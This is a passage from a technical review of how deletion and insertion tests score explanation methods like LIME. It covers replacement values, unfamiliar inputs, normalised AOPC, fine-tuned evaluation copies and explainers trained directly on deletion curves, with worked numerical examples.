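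I also doubt that the correction addresses the right error. It reduces high probabilities on unfamiliar images, which Qiu and colleagues regard as overconfident. But the main worry about deletion is that unfamiliarity *lowers* the score and makes an explanation look good, and multiplying by $s$ lowers the score further. Suppose deletion guided by one explanation halves the probability from 0.90 to 0.45 while the image still looks familiar, with $s = 1$. Deletion guided by another leaves the probability at 0.90 but makes the image unfamiliar, with $s = 0.4$. The corrected scores are 0.45 and 0.36, so the second explanation gets the better score even though its deletions removed no evidence (derived here).

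LIME+ takes the same approach, multiplying the model's output for each masked copy by the copy's inlier score before fitting the surrogate. This can give weight to superpixels that have no effect on the model's output. If a model outputs 0.50 for every input, ordinary LIME gives every superpixel a weight of zero, but LIME+ would give positive weights to the superpixels that make a picture look familiar (derived here).

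Qiu and colleagues did not compute deletion areas for LIME, because its output is not an ordinary heatmap. Instead, they showed 39 people explanations of 10 images, and the participants preferred LIME+ on all five measures, including trust and satisfaction. These preferences are evidence that people find LIME+ plausible, but they don't bear on whether it describes the model better.

### Nudging pixels instead of removing them

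In *EvalAttAI*, Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) object to replacing pixels, because this creates sharp contrasts that the model never learned to process, and to retraining, because this changes the model. Their test adds a scaled-down copy of the attribution map to the image in small steps and measures how much accuracy falls. The pixels change so little that the image still looks normal.

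Testing with very small changes to the input avoids the large holes but measures something different. For such changes, the gradient gives the direction in which the output changes fastest, so the test favors gradient-based explanations. LIME's weights estimate the effect of removing a whole patch, so there is no reason to expect them to predict the effect of slightly brightening every pixel in it (derived here).

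### Training the model to expect gaps

The remaining option is to train the model on masked inputs. Hase and colleagues added to each training batch a second copy of its texts, with the same labels but with at least half of the words masked at random. The models became much more robust to missing words, and accuracy on ordinary texts fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. The choice of replacement for missing words also made a difference, but the extra training helped far more. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) applied a similar procedure to RoBERTa, a widely used language model, and found no loss of performance on 16 datasets. A statistical test confirmed that masked texts were no longer out of distribution for the model.

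If an organisation deploys the model trained in this way, the objection to ROAR doesn't apply, because the model being tested is the one people use. This is the most convincing remedy here, but only people who control the training can use it, and LIME is attractive mainly because it can explain a model that its user can't alter. The training also teaches a model to predict the label from whatever words are left, which probably makes it behave more like the OR model. Its deletion areas may therefore be larger than those of the original model, even for equally good explanations.

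Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, use the idea for evaluation only. They fine-tune a copy of the model (train it a little further) on inputs with random parts missing. They then remove a random subset of the features that an explanation ranks highly, but never more than the copy was trained to handle. The same copy can be used to evaluate every explanation method, and because the parts missing during fine-tuning are random, they cannot leak which features an explanation ranks highly.

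To check whether the test ranks explanations correctly, Zheng and colleagues made increasingly noisy versions of an explanation, so they knew the correct order from best to worst. The table shows the rank correlations for removing important pixels from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. A value of −1 means the test recovered the correct order, and +1 means it reversed the order.

| Test | SmoothGrad-Squared | Grad-CAM |
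|---|---|---|
| Ordinary removal | −0.68 | 0.81 |
| ROAR | −0.66 | 0.99 |
| Random partial removal, no fine-tuning | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| F-Fidelity | −1.00 | −0.60 |

For Grad-CAM, ordinary removal and ROAR both tended to give better scores to the noisier explanations. In ordinary removal, this is probably because noise breaks up Grad-CAM's smooth regions into scattered pixels, and removing those does more damage. F-Fidelity tended to give better scores to the less noisy explanations, as it should, but didn't get the full order right. For SmoothGrad-Squared, an explanation that averages many noisy gradient maps, removing fewer pixels was enough, and fine-tuning brought no further improvement.

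The confound is more serious in some settings than in others. On a dataset of short film reviews, with an older type of language network, ordinary removal already recovered the correct order perfectly. But that test involved telling an explanation from a noisier version of itself, which is easier than comparing LIME with a different method. F-Fidelity also queries a fine-tuned copy of the model, which Zheng and colleagues call a surrogate, so a good score does not establish whether the original model uses the same features.

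Familiar inputs don't guarantee good results for LIME, either. Hase and colleagues used their specially trained models to compare several explanation methods on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, giving each method the same number of model queries. LIME did not consistently beat random search, which tries random sets of words and keeps the best. Only Hase and colleagues' own search method did.

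## How much does the replacement value decide?

Most image networks cannot process a picture with pixels missing, so a tester who removes a patch has to put something in its place. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) lists the replacements that explanation methods use, including zeros, colours extended from neighbouring pixels and content from a generative model. The choice of replacement often changes which explanation method gets the best deletion score.

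In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard and colleagues tested how the replacement value affects deletion scores. They scored more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50, a standard image network, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and repeated the test with 11 replacements. Some were flat colours, such as zero, a random colour or the average colour of the dataset. The others were random noise, shuffled pixels, and versions of the photograph with part of its frequency content scrambled. The ranking of the methods changed with the replacement, and they conclude that deletion is unreliable for comparing attribution methods. They found the same problem in a vision transformer, a newer type of network.

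Every attribution method ran with its default settings, so a method that masks the input itself, such as RISE, kept its own replacement value while the test's value varied. Such a method has an advantage when the two values match, which may explain some of the changes in the methods' ranking.

Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, give a small example with handwritten digits. They scored three explanation methods twice, changing only whether they replaced pixels with uniform noise or blurred them. Lower scores are better.

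| Explanation method | Uniform noise | Blurring |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Saliency (the plain gradient) | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

Switching the replacement to blurring moves LRP, the method of Bach and colleagues, from last place to first. Both replacements are common, so a researcher who wanted LRP to win could choose blurring, and reviewers would be unlikely to object. Wickstrøm and colleagues call this an attack on the evaluation and show how to search for the settings that most favour a chosen method.

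The replacement also matters more than the other choices a tester makes. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, removed superpixels in random order, without using an explanation method, and measured how much the area changed as they varied one part of the set-up at a time. The area typically varied by 0.188 with the replacement, 0.074 with the number of superpixels, 0.055 with the model and 0.037 with the shape of the superpixels. Since no explanation method was used, these differences come entirely from the test.

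### A linear model has no single best order

One might hope that the instability comes from the complexity of large networks. Picard and colleagues show that it doesn't, because it already occurs in a linear model. If pixel $i$ has value $x_i$ and coefficient $w_i$, replacing it with the value $r_i$ lowers the score by

$$w_i\,(x_i - r_i).$$

In a linear model, the drop in output from replacing pixel $i$ has the same formula as the LIME weight for a single pixel. The best removal order sorts the pixels by this drop, so it depends on the replacement value $r_i$.

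The first of their two propositions concerns replacement with zero, where the drop is $w_i x_i$. Gradient times input, integrated gradients, RISE, and occlusion (which covers one part of the input at a time) all rank a linear model's pixels by this drop, so they get the smallest possible area. LIME would produce the same ranking if it treated each pixel as a feature and also replaced it with zero (derived here).

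In the second proposition, the tester adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each removed pixel. The noise averages 1/2, so it *raises* the expected score by $w_i/2$, whatever the pixel's value. Removing the pixels with the highest coefficients first therefore gives the largest expected area, and the reverse order gives the smallest (derived here). If the noise averaged zero, every order would have the same expected area. Picard and colleagues are right that the best order sorts by $w_i$ alone, but they have the direction wrong. They conclude that this order favours saliency and SmoothGrad, a version of saliency averaged over noisy copies of the image.

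Their broader claim still holds after the correction, as a two-pixel model shows. Pixel P has value 0.9 and coefficient 1, and pixel Q has value 0.6 and coefficient 2 (all figures derived here).

| What the tester does to a pixel | Change in score from P | Change in score from Q | Best pixel to remove first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets it to 0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | Q |
| Sets it to 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.2 | P |
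| Sets it to 1 | +0.1 | +0.8 | P |
| Adds noise that averages 0.5 | +0.5 | +1.0 | P |

An explanation that ranks Q first gets the best possible area in the first row and the worst possible in the other three, even though the model and the picture are the same in all four. We therefore can't say which pixel matters more here without specifying what value replaces a deleted pixel.

### Emptying a patch without making the picture strange

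Picard and colleagues propose two requirements for a replacement value. It should remove the information in a patch, and it should leave a picture that still resembles the training data, since otherwise the score may fall because the input is unfamiliar. They measured removal by how far the network's logits fell, and unfamiliarity by the distance from the altered picture to the nearest training example, as represented inside the network. None of the standard replacements did well on both measures, and those that removed more information also produced pictures further from the training data.

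Insertion's rankings on the ResNet50 barely changed with the replacement value, but Picard and colleagues don't find this reassuring. An insertion curve starts from a picture made entirely of replacement values, and about 80 per cent of its area came from pictures that were far from the training data. A method can score well simply by bringing the picture closer to the training data in a few steps. Deletion starts from the intact photograph, and most of its area came from pictures that were still fairly close to the training data.

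An inpainter, a generative model that fills a gap with plausible content, is an obvious candidate for a better replacement. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, cut the bird out of 1,000 photographs and filled the hole in four ways. A classifier that recognised 92.3 per cent of the original birds still recognised 26.4 per cent after blurring and 13.3 per cent after greying out, probably because the outline remained visible. It recognised 8.9 per cent after inpainting and 4.4 per cent after filling with random noise, but noise produces the least natural pictures.

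However, an inpainter fills the gap based on the rest of the photograph. Picard and colleagues return to the classifier that relies on snow. If a good explanation ranks the snow first, the tester removes it and the inpainter paints new snow there, so the score stays high and the explanation looks bad. If the tester removes the dog instead, the inpainter replaces it with more snow. Picard and colleagues also show a case in which a scattered mask and a very different, structured mask lead to nearly the same reconstructed picture, so the deletion scores would be similar. They conclude that the replacement should not depend on the image.

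How much the replacement value matters should depend on the model. When the ResNet50 was given pictures made only of a standard replacement, it often assigned them to some class with confidence, so a patch that looks empty to a person can still carry evidence for the network. Blücher and colleagues found a related effect in two networks with the same architecture but different training. When they covered superpixels with the dataset's average colour, one network lost confidence quickly, while the other still recognised heavily covered photographs because it had apparently learned in training to ignore flat patches.

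Picard and colleagues therefore search for a picture that activates the network as little as possible. They start from the average frequency content of the dataset and adjust only the phases, which determine where the patterns appear, to bring the activations in the network's second-to-last layer as close to zero as possible. If these activations were zero, the final layer's output would depend only on its built-in constants. They produced such pictures for nine networks, and the results varied greatly between networks. On the ResNet50, this replacement offered a better trade-off between removal and familiarity than the standard ones.

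That is an improvement on both measures, but the construction almost guarantees it. The method minimises the signal that reaches the logits, and a picture with near-zero activations cannot be very far from the training example with the smallest activations. Picard and colleagues do not show that rankings made with the new replacement are closer to the truth. A picture that is neutral as a whole may also stop being neutral when the tester pastes patches of it into a photograph. Finally, the search needs access to the network's internals, which many users of LIME don't have.

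### LIME's mean colour and the test's zero

Picard and colleagues tried 11 replacement values, but not LIME's default, which is the mean colour of each superpixel. Their "local mean" is the average colour of the whole photograph.

Replacing a superpixel with its mean colour may hide very little, because its pixels are already similar. In *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, Sokol and Flach (2020) show a photograph that a network labels "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83 per cent. When they covered every segment but one with its own mean colour, the image still looked like a simplified painting of the dog, and the probability was 77 per cent. When they used black instead, it was 9 per cent.

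Sokol and Flach found the same pattern when they repeated the comparison on 100 ImageNet photographs, each divided into between 5 and 40 segments, using eight colouring schemes. Mean colour changed the network's prediction less than any other scheme, and the gap widened as the segments became smaller. The fixed colours all had similar effects, whether black, white or pink. LIME usually uses about 60 superpixels, which is more than they tested, and mean colour hid the least when there were the most segments. Sokol and Flach advise against using mean colour.

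Garreau and Mardaoui warn that LIME can give an important patch a weight close to zero if the replacement resembles the patch. A linear model with two superpixels shows how badly LIME can then do in a deletion test that replaces pixels with zeros (all figures derived here). Superpixel A has two pixels, each with value 0.8 and coefficient 1. Superpixel B has two pixels with values 0.2 and 0.6 and coefficients 0 and 1. The model's score is 1.6 + 0.6 = 2.2.

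The mean of A is 0.8, so filling A with its mean colour changes nothing, and LIME gives it a weight of 0. The mean of B is 0.4. Filling B lowers its second pixel by 0.2, so LIME gives B a weight of 0.2 and ranks it first. The table shows the scores along the deletion curve for both orders.

| Replacement in the test | LIME's order (B, then A) | Area | Other order (A, then B) | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
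| Zero | 2.2, 1.6, 0 | 1.35 | 2.2, 0.6, 0 | 0.85 |
| Mean colour of the superpixel | 2.2, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.05 | 2.2, 2.2, 2.0 | 2.15 |

LIME's order gives the best possible area when the deletion test replaces patches with their mean colour, but the worst possible area when it replaces them with zeros, where even random removal would average 1.10. LIME's weights are correct in both cases, because the model is linear, the surrogate fits it perfectly and there is no sampling error. The bad score arises only because the test measures the effect of painting a patch black, while LIME estimated the effect of smoothing it. If the user sets LIME's replacement to zero, the weights become 1.6 for A and 0.6 for B, and LIME ranks A first.

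Even a replacement value of zero can mean black or medium grey, depending on when the tester applies it. Image networks usually receive pixel values after a preprocessing step that subtracts the dataset's average colour, so pixels are black if set to zero before this step and grey if set to zero after it. Agarwal and Nguyen describe their zero image as grey for this reason. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by labelling its results "Deletion (grey)", and other papers could easily do the same.

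The text version of LIME creates a different mismatch because it deletes every occurrence of a word together, whereas deletion tests often remove words by position. *Towards Symbolic XAI* (2024), for example, discards individual words by their place in the sentence.

Suppose a review contains "good" three times and "great" once. Each "good" adds 0.15 to the probability of a positive verdict, "great" adds 0.30, and the probability without any of them is 0.10. LIME gives "good" a weight of 0.45 for its three occurrences together, and "great" a weight of 0.30. If the test removes all occurrences of a word in one step, LIME's order gives an area of 0.44 and the reverse order gives 0.51. If the test removes one occurrence at a time, LIME's order removes all three occurrences of "good" before "great", although each contributes less, and the area is 0.53. Random order averages 0.475 and the best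 order gives 0.42 (derived here). Dividing each LIME weight by the word's number of occurrences corrects for this, but only if the occurrences contribute equally.

### Combining the two removal orders

Blücher and colleagues accept that no replacement is ideal and try to make the score less sensitive to the choice. They built 40 versions of the test from five replacements, four numbers of superpixels and two networks. They used each version to rank several gradient-based methods, LRP and a random baseline on 100 ImageNet photographs. They got 17 different rankings when they removed the most relevant features first and 23 when they removed the least relevant first.

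Their diagnosis starts from $R$, the area under the curve when features are removed at random. When the most relevant features are removed first, a good explanation has to score below $R$, but by at most $R$, because a probability can't fall below zero. When the least relevant are removed first, it has to score above $R$, but by at most $1 - R$. Harsh replacements make $R$ small. Patches from another photograph do this because they bring in contradictory evidence. The most-relevant-first test then can't separate good explanations from bad ones by much. Gentle replacements make $R$ large, which limits the least-relevant-first test in the same way.

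They therefore subtract the most-relevant-first area from the least-relevant-first area, which cancels $R$, and call the result the symmetric relevance gain. This is the same gap between the two areas that exposed the misplaced superpixel in both the AND and the OR model. Across the 40 versions of the test it produced only 7 different rankings, and the remaining disagreements concerned neighbouring or low-ranked methods. The score also varied less across the versions, with a variance of 0.0005 for LRP, compared with 0.011 for the most-relevant-first score.

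Picard and colleagues tried the combined score on 12 attribution methods with 10 replacements and found that the ranking still depended on the replacement. They judge the score to be as unstable as deletion or insertion alone. They say Blücher and colleagues got a different result because they had not included replacements that remove much of the information. The two groups also tracked different outputs. Blücher and colleagues used the class probability, which has fixed limits, whereas the definition in *Back to the Baseline* uses the logit, which has no fixed limits.

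A simpler reason why the combined score can't solve the whole problem is that the replacement can change which order is correct. In the example with superpixels A and B, this changes the sign of the combined score for LIME's order, from 0.85 − 1.35 = −0.50 when the replacement is zero to 2.15 − 2.05 = +0.10 when it is the mean colour (derived here). Subtracting one area from the other removes the effect of how harsh the replacement is overall, but not its effect on which superpixel matters more.

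Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest ranking the methods across many settings, which makes it harder to choose a replacement that favours a particular method. However, averaging the ranks of A and B over zero and mean colour would produce a tie, even though their order reverses between the two replacements.

### Should the test use LIME's replacement?

If the test fills superpixels the way LIME does, a poor area under the curve means that LIME estimated the effects of that replacement badly or that interactions between superpixels affected the result. Using the same replacement makes the result easier to interpret, but it favours LIME over methods that don't use that replacement. It also hides a bad choice of replacement. A mean-colour test would have supported LIME's ranking of B above A without revealing that A supplies most of the score.

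A deletion test that uses a different replacement value from LIME's applies the same value to every method, but some methods may have already used that value to produce their explanations, as RISE does with zeros. LIME then scores worse because its explanation describes a different change to the image. The deletion curve cannot separate the effect of this mismatch from any real errors in LIME's weights.

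Blücher and colleagues measured how much Shapley values, which also come from masked inputs, benefit from using the same replacement in the explanation and the test. They computed the values with four replacements and tested each version with all four, using both the most-relevant-first score and the combined one. The matching version won six of the eight comparisons and lost the other two by less than 0.002. In one test, the combined score fell from 0.47 for the matching version to 0.40 for the worst mismatch, which still beat LRP at 0.35. A mismatch could lower LIME's score more, because none of the four replacements changes the image as little as filling a superpixel with its own mean colour.

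Matching LIME's replacement method to the test's doesn't always help, either. Agarwal and Nguyen ran two versions of LIME on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, one that greyed out superpixels and one that filled them in with an inpainter, and tested both by setting pixels to zero. They described the grey version as the closer match to the test, yet its average deletion area was 0.136, compared with 0.117 for the inpainting version and 0.208 for random maps.

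This is probably because grey patches made LIME's own data worse. The classifier labelled about a fifth of the grey copies "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or a kind of mushroom, whatever the original photograph showed. It also gave the explained class a probability near zero in many copies, regardless of which superpixels were hidden. LIME then has little variation to learn from, and its weights change with the random seed. The inpainted copies gave more stable weights, and this stability apparently mattered more than the mismatch with the test.

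The best choice of replacement value seems to depend on what the user wants to know. Someone who asks what the network would do if part of the picture were blacked out should use black in both LIME and the deletion test. A researcher comparing LIME with other masking methods should use the test's replacement value for all of them. The lime package accepts a fixed colour in place of the mean, so this requires only one more run per image. If LIME's score improves sharply after the change, the earlier score mostly reflected the mismatch between LIME's replacement value and the test's.

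## When can two deletion areas be compared?

Published deletion areas nearly always lie between 0 and 1, but that doesn't mean they share a scale. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) scored the same explanation methods on the same image classifier under two protocols. One used 50,000 photographs and averaged over three replacement values. The other used 5,000 photographs that the classifier recognised with high confidence, and replaced pixels with black.

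| Method | Area, 50,000 photographs | Area, 5,000 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| TIS, which removes groups of image patches | 0.142 | 0.196 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.186 | 0.222 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.286 | 0.241 |

TIS beats integrated gradients under both protocols. But the 0.196 for TIS and the 0.186 for integrated gradients come from different protocols, so a reader who found them in separate papers and compared them would conclude that integrated gradients is better.

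Two deletion areas can differ solely because their starting probabilities differ. In the photograph that Ribeiro and colleagues used, the network gave "electric guitar" a probability of 0.32 and "Labrador" 0.21. If both probabilities fell to zero in a straight line, the areas would be 0.16 and 0.105 (derived here), although neither explanation would rank the superpixels better than the other. Dividing each area by its starting probability would remove this difference, but not differences caused by the curve's shape.

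### Sharper probabilities, same ranking

Suppose a developer sharpens the classifier for the five-word review by doubling its log-odds. A probability of 0.90 becomes 0.99, and 0.10 becomes 0.01. Every probability stays on the same side of 0.5, so the classifier's decisions don't change. The correct ranking of the words doesn't change either, and LIME would still find it with enough masked copies. The table gives the deletion area for four rankings (all figures calculated for this report).

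| Output on the curve | Correct order | Two strongest words swapped | Third-strongest word last | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| Sharpened probability | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| Log-odds | −0.75 | −0.67 | −0.63 | 0.75 |

Sharpening improves the area of the correct order from 0.34 to 0.27, although the explanation is no better. The two flawed rankings tie on the original probability, but the ranking with the third word last scores better on the sharpened probability, and the ranking with the swapped words scores better on the log-odds. This is because sharpening magnifies differences near 0.5, where the swap worsens the curve, while log-odds magnify differences near 0 and 1. So even two explanations of one prediction can reverse order when the tester switches from probabilities to logits.

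### The best and worst possible scores

*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring each AOPC score against the best and worst scores that any ranking could achieve. AOPC is the average drop in the model's output, and a higher score is better.

They begin with two linear models of four features, both of which output 1 for the same input. One has coefficients of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and its correct ranking gets an AOPC of 0.75. The other has coefficients of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and its correct ranking gets 0.90. The deletion areas are 0.375 and 0.225 (calculated for this report). Both explanations are perfect, and the scores differ only because the second model relies mostly on one feature.

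Because of interactions between features, two models' score ranges may not overlap at all. Every ranking scores between 0.325 and 0.6 for a model that combines its features with OR, and between 0.65 and 0.925 for one that combines them with AND. The worst ranking for the AND model therefore scores higher than the best ranking for the OR model.

The normalised score is

$$\mathrm{NAOPC} = \frac{\mathrm{AOPC} - L}{U - L},$$

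where $L$ and $U$ are the lowest and highest AOPC that any order achieves for that model and input. (The equation printed in the paper subtracts $U$ in the numerator, but the accompanying algorithm subtracts $L$.) A score of 1 means that no order does better. Deletion areas can be normalised in the same way, as the worst area minus the actual one, divided by the worst minus the best, and the result is the same number (derived here).

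Normalising removes most but not all of the effect of sharpening. In the five-word review, both flawed rankings have a normalised score of 0.94 before sharpening. After sharpening, their scores are 0.92 and 0.97 (derived here).

Finding $L$ and $U$ is difficult. For texts of up to 12 words, Edin and colleagues tried every deletion order, which means 479 million orders for 12 words. A program could find the best order with less computation by storing the model's output for each of the 4,096 possible subsets of the 12 words and working from those (derived here). For longer texts they used beam search, which builds an order one word at a time. At each step it tries every remaining word and keeps only the $B$ partial orders with the best running totals. They ran one search for the highest AOPC and another for the lowest.

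The beam search takes on the order of $BN^2$ model queries for $N$ features and a beam of width $B$. With $B = 5$ and BERT, a small language model from 2018, Edin and colleagues needed about a minute for a text of 100 words or word pieces, and about ten minutes for one of 512. A width of 5 was enough for most of their datasets, but news articles needed 1,000. They suspect that in those articles several words have to be deleted together before the prediction changes, so a narrow beam discards the right order too early. If the beam is too narrow, the limits it finds are too close together, and the normalised score can exceed 1 (derived here).

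For an image with 60 superpixels, a beam search of width 5 would need about 18,000 queries, compared with 1,000 for the LIME explanation and 61 for its deletion curve (derived here). The limits don't depend on the explanation, though, so one search per image is enough for every method in the comparison.

### What changes after normalising

Edin and colleagues tested explanation methods, including LIME, on language models using sentiment, news and inference datasets. On very short Yelp reviews, the highest possible AOPC was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. A score of 0.25 would be close to the maximum for the first model but poor for the second.

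LIME's raw scores on these reviews misleadingly suggest that it explains one of the six models much better than another. The two raw scores were 0.68 and 0.50, but after normalising with exact limits they were 0.84 and 0.83. For DecompX, a method designed for transformer networks, normalising reversed the order of two models, changing their scores from 0.61 and 0.51 to 0.69 and 0.84.

They used Kendall's rank correlation to summarise such changes. It is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. On news articles, the correlation between raw and normalised comprehensiveness was 0.25 for rankings of models and 0.90 for rankings of explanation methods. The news comparison involved only three models, so swapping two of them changes the correlation a lot. On longer Yelp reviews, the correlations were 0.87 for models and 0.97 for methods. Rankings of models changed more than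 rankings of methods in every case except sufficiency on the inference dataset, where the models kept exactly the same order.

The ranking of methods is so stable because, for a single input, normalising applies the same linear rescaling to every method. This can't change which method scores best on that input, only how much the input counts in the average (derived here). Someone who compares LIME with another method on the same model and the same inputs can therefore usually skip the search for limits, as Edin and colleagues also advise. But they recommend the search for any comparison between models, even two copies of one architecture trained from different random seeds. They found eleven studies at major venues that had compared unnormalised scores across models.

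Normalising works poorly when the limits are close together. If each of the five words in the review contributed 0.16, every order would have an area of 0.50 and the normalised score would be zero divided by zero. If the contributions were almost equal, a trivial difference in area would cover the whole range from 0 to 1 after normalising, and it would have as much weight in the average as a serious mistake elsewhere (derived here).

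Normalised scores can still differ between models. On the longer Yelp reviews, DecompX scored 0.75 for one model and 0.44 for another. Edin and colleagues suspect that the second model violates the assumption, made by most explanation methods, that features are independent, but they haven't verified this. A low normalised score is more informative than a low raw one because it means that the search found an order with a much better result.

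### Two cheaper references

A tester who lacks the compute for the search can compare the curve with a straight line from its first point to its last, as Hama and colleagues do. This needs no extra queries, because the curve already contains both points. A random-order control would instead take about 1,200 queries for twenty random orders of 60 superpixels (derived here).

The two references agree if the model is additive. Hama and colleagues derive how far interactions move them apart. Converted to the deletion area (derived here), the average over all random orders is

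$$\mathbb{E}[A] = m - \frac{n+1}{2n}\sum_{|u| \ge 2}\frac{|u|-1}{|u|+1}\,\Delta_u,$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of the first and last scores, which is also the area under the straight line. As before, $\Delta_u$ is the interaction among the features in the set $u$, and $|u|$ is the number of features in it. If the model needs two features together, their interaction is positive and random orders fall below the line. If the features can substitute for each other, random orders stay above it. With four features and a single pairwise interaction of +1, the formula subtracts 5/24 from the midpoint, which gives the average of 0.29 for the AND model.

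Comparing a curve with the line can therefore make a random ranking look good or a useful one look worthless. Hama and colleagues trained a network to predict a mass from 16 measurements of colliding electrons. They scored deletion by how far the curve ran below the line, added up over its points, so higher is better. When they replaced measurements with their averages, LIME scored 1.4 and random orders averaged −4.3, so LIME did much better than chance even though its score looks negligible on its own. The plain gradient, at −4.0, was hardly better than random. When they used values from a similar real collision instead, random orders averaged −0.3, close to the line. Random orders are the safer reference, but they don't show how much better the best order would do.

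Comparisons are also far more precise if every method explains the same inputs. On predictions of house prices in Bangalore, Hama and colleagues report insertion scores of 0.628 for Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and 0.572 for integrated gradients. Each has a standard error of about 0.03, so the gap of 0.057 could be mistaken for noise. But they also subtracted one score from the other for each house, and the standard error of the average difference was only 0.007. It was smaller because most of the variation came from differences between houses that affected both methods alike. Readers can't work out this smaller error if a paper publishes only the two averages and their standard errors.

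### Removing the same amount

Deletion curves are comparable only if corresponding points represent the same amount of removed input. Huang and Chan (2026) show the problem in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, which examines two "soft" tests for language models that use attribution scores as probabilities. In one test, a word with a score of 0.8 has an 80 per cent chance of staying in the text, and the explanation does well if the model's output stays close to the original. A method that gives high scores to everything therefore gets a good result because it keeps most of the text.

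Huang and Chan correct this by raising all of a method's scores to a power chosen so that the average chance of keeping a word equals a fixed target. They repeat the test for targets from 5 to 95 per cent and take the area under the resulting curve. They did not test LIME. The table shows some of their results for the language model Llama 3.1 8B on film reviews. Higher scores are better in both columns.

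| Attribution method | Expected words kept, original test | Original score | Score with equal amounts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 |

In the original test, random scores beat every method except Huang and Chan's own, Grad-ELLM, but when equal amounts were kept, random scores came last.

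Their companion test removes the high-scoring words instead, and Grad-ELLM has the best average over five datasets (0.919). This average has the problem Edin and colleagues describe. The test divides each change in output by the change from erasing the whole text, and the results run from about 1.6 to 2.4 on one question-answering dataset but stay below 0.82 on the other four. Grad-ELLM ranks first because of that dataset's larger scale. Without that dataset, Grad-ELLM's average is 0.55, and Value Zeroing and plain attention weights lead with 0.57 (derived here).

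LIME needs a similar control because its superpixels differ in size. Suppose an image has four superpixels, covering 50, 20, 20 and 10 per cent of the pixels, and removing them in that order lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.30, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. The area is 0.29 if the horizontal axis shows the fraction of superpixels removed, but 0.40 if it shows the fraction of pixels removed (derived here). A tester who compares LIME with a pixel-based method should use the fraction of pixels for both. For text, the equivalent measure is the fraction of word positions removed when LIME deletes every occurrence of a repeated word at once.

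### Training on the curve itself

One can train an explanation method to produce a low deletion area. Møller and colleagues did something similar with Ra-NEM, a network that ranks the pixels of each training photograph. For a random number $k$, the method keeps the $k$ highest-ranked pixels and replaces the rest with zeros, noise or a blurred copy. Training favors rankings that lead the classifier to give a high probability to the class it originally predicted. Because $k$ is random, the average reward over many draws estimates the area under an insertion curve. Sorting has no useful gradient, so the method uses a smooth approximation of the selection during training.

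Møller and colleagues treat deletion as the mirror image of insertion, but their definition removes the least important pixels first. Training therefore never includes the usual deletion test, which removes the top-ranked pixels from an otherwise intact photograph. They report only the insertion area minus the deletion area, so the two effects can't be separated. On this combined score, Ra-NEM came first on three of four classifiers. On VGG16, an older network, it came fifth with 0.395, behind RISE at 0.532. They think this is because Ra-NEM's trained network only predicts a ranking, whereas most rival methods use the classifier's response to the particular photograph.

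*Learn to Rank*, which optimises the curves directly, appeared six months before the paper by Møller and colleagues, who knew of no earlier method that did so. Its network, AHA, divides the image into a grid of regions, ranks them using a smooth approximation of sorting, and learns to minimise the deletion area minus the insertion area. Unlike Ra-NEM, it trains on removing the most important regions. Schinagl and colleagues evaluated it on photographs outside the training set. For the vision transformer in the first table of this section, its deletion area under the 50,000-photograph protocol was 0.138, slightly better than the 0.142 for TIS. Three further optimisation steps on each photograph lowered it to 0.122.

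An older method, MDA, optimises both curves separately for each image, which takes almost 14 seconds. Under the 5,000-photograph protocol, which comes from MDA's developers, MDA had a worse deletion area than TIS (0.232 against 0.196) but a much better insertion area. Optimising a combination of two scores doesn't guarantee a good result on each.

Møller and colleagues argue that optimising these areas directly is the principled approach for anyone who considers them a desirable property of an explanation. This is right if the user wants to know which pixels to black out to make the score fall fastest. For that question, Edin and colleagues' beam search would also serve as an explanation method, and there would be little reason to run LIME.

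Most people use the area as evidence of faithfulness, and for that purpose a low area from AHA is weaker evidence than the same area from a method that was not trained on the test. Schinagl and colleagues call the deletion and insertion areas proxy measures and warn that a network trained to rank single pixels could learn to exploit weaknesses of the classifier's architecture. This would lower the deletion area without identifying anything the classifier normally relies on. To discourage this, they rank regions instead of pixels, vary the grid at random and penalise isolated peaks.

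Both groups looked for evidence beyond the trained objective. Møller and colleagues trained a version of Ra-NEM with only noise as the replacement and tested it with zeros and blurring. It scored 0.465, almost the same as the 0.468 of the version trained with all three, so the result doesn't depend on training with the test's replacement values. Schinagl and colleagues used ROAD, where AHA narrowly beat TIS, by 0.555 to 0.543. But ROAD is also a removal test and differs mainly in how it fills the gaps. They also found that AHA's maps overlap well with the outlines of objects, which makes the maps plausible but not necessarily faithful.

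Their most useful check used a classifier with a known flaw. They further trained a copy of the vision transformer on photographs in which every pair of sunglasses appeared with a small white circle, and it learned to use the circle. AHA had trained only on the original classifier. Its first map for the altered classifier highlighted the usual features of sunglasses and missed the circle. The circle became prominent only after a few optimisation steps on the altered classifier.

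## What do published deletion scores for LIME establish?

Petsiuk and colleagues published the first deletion scores for LIME in the paper that introduced the test. They compared four explanation methods on ImageNet's validation photographs, using two networks. Their own method, RISE, had the best result in every column of the results table.

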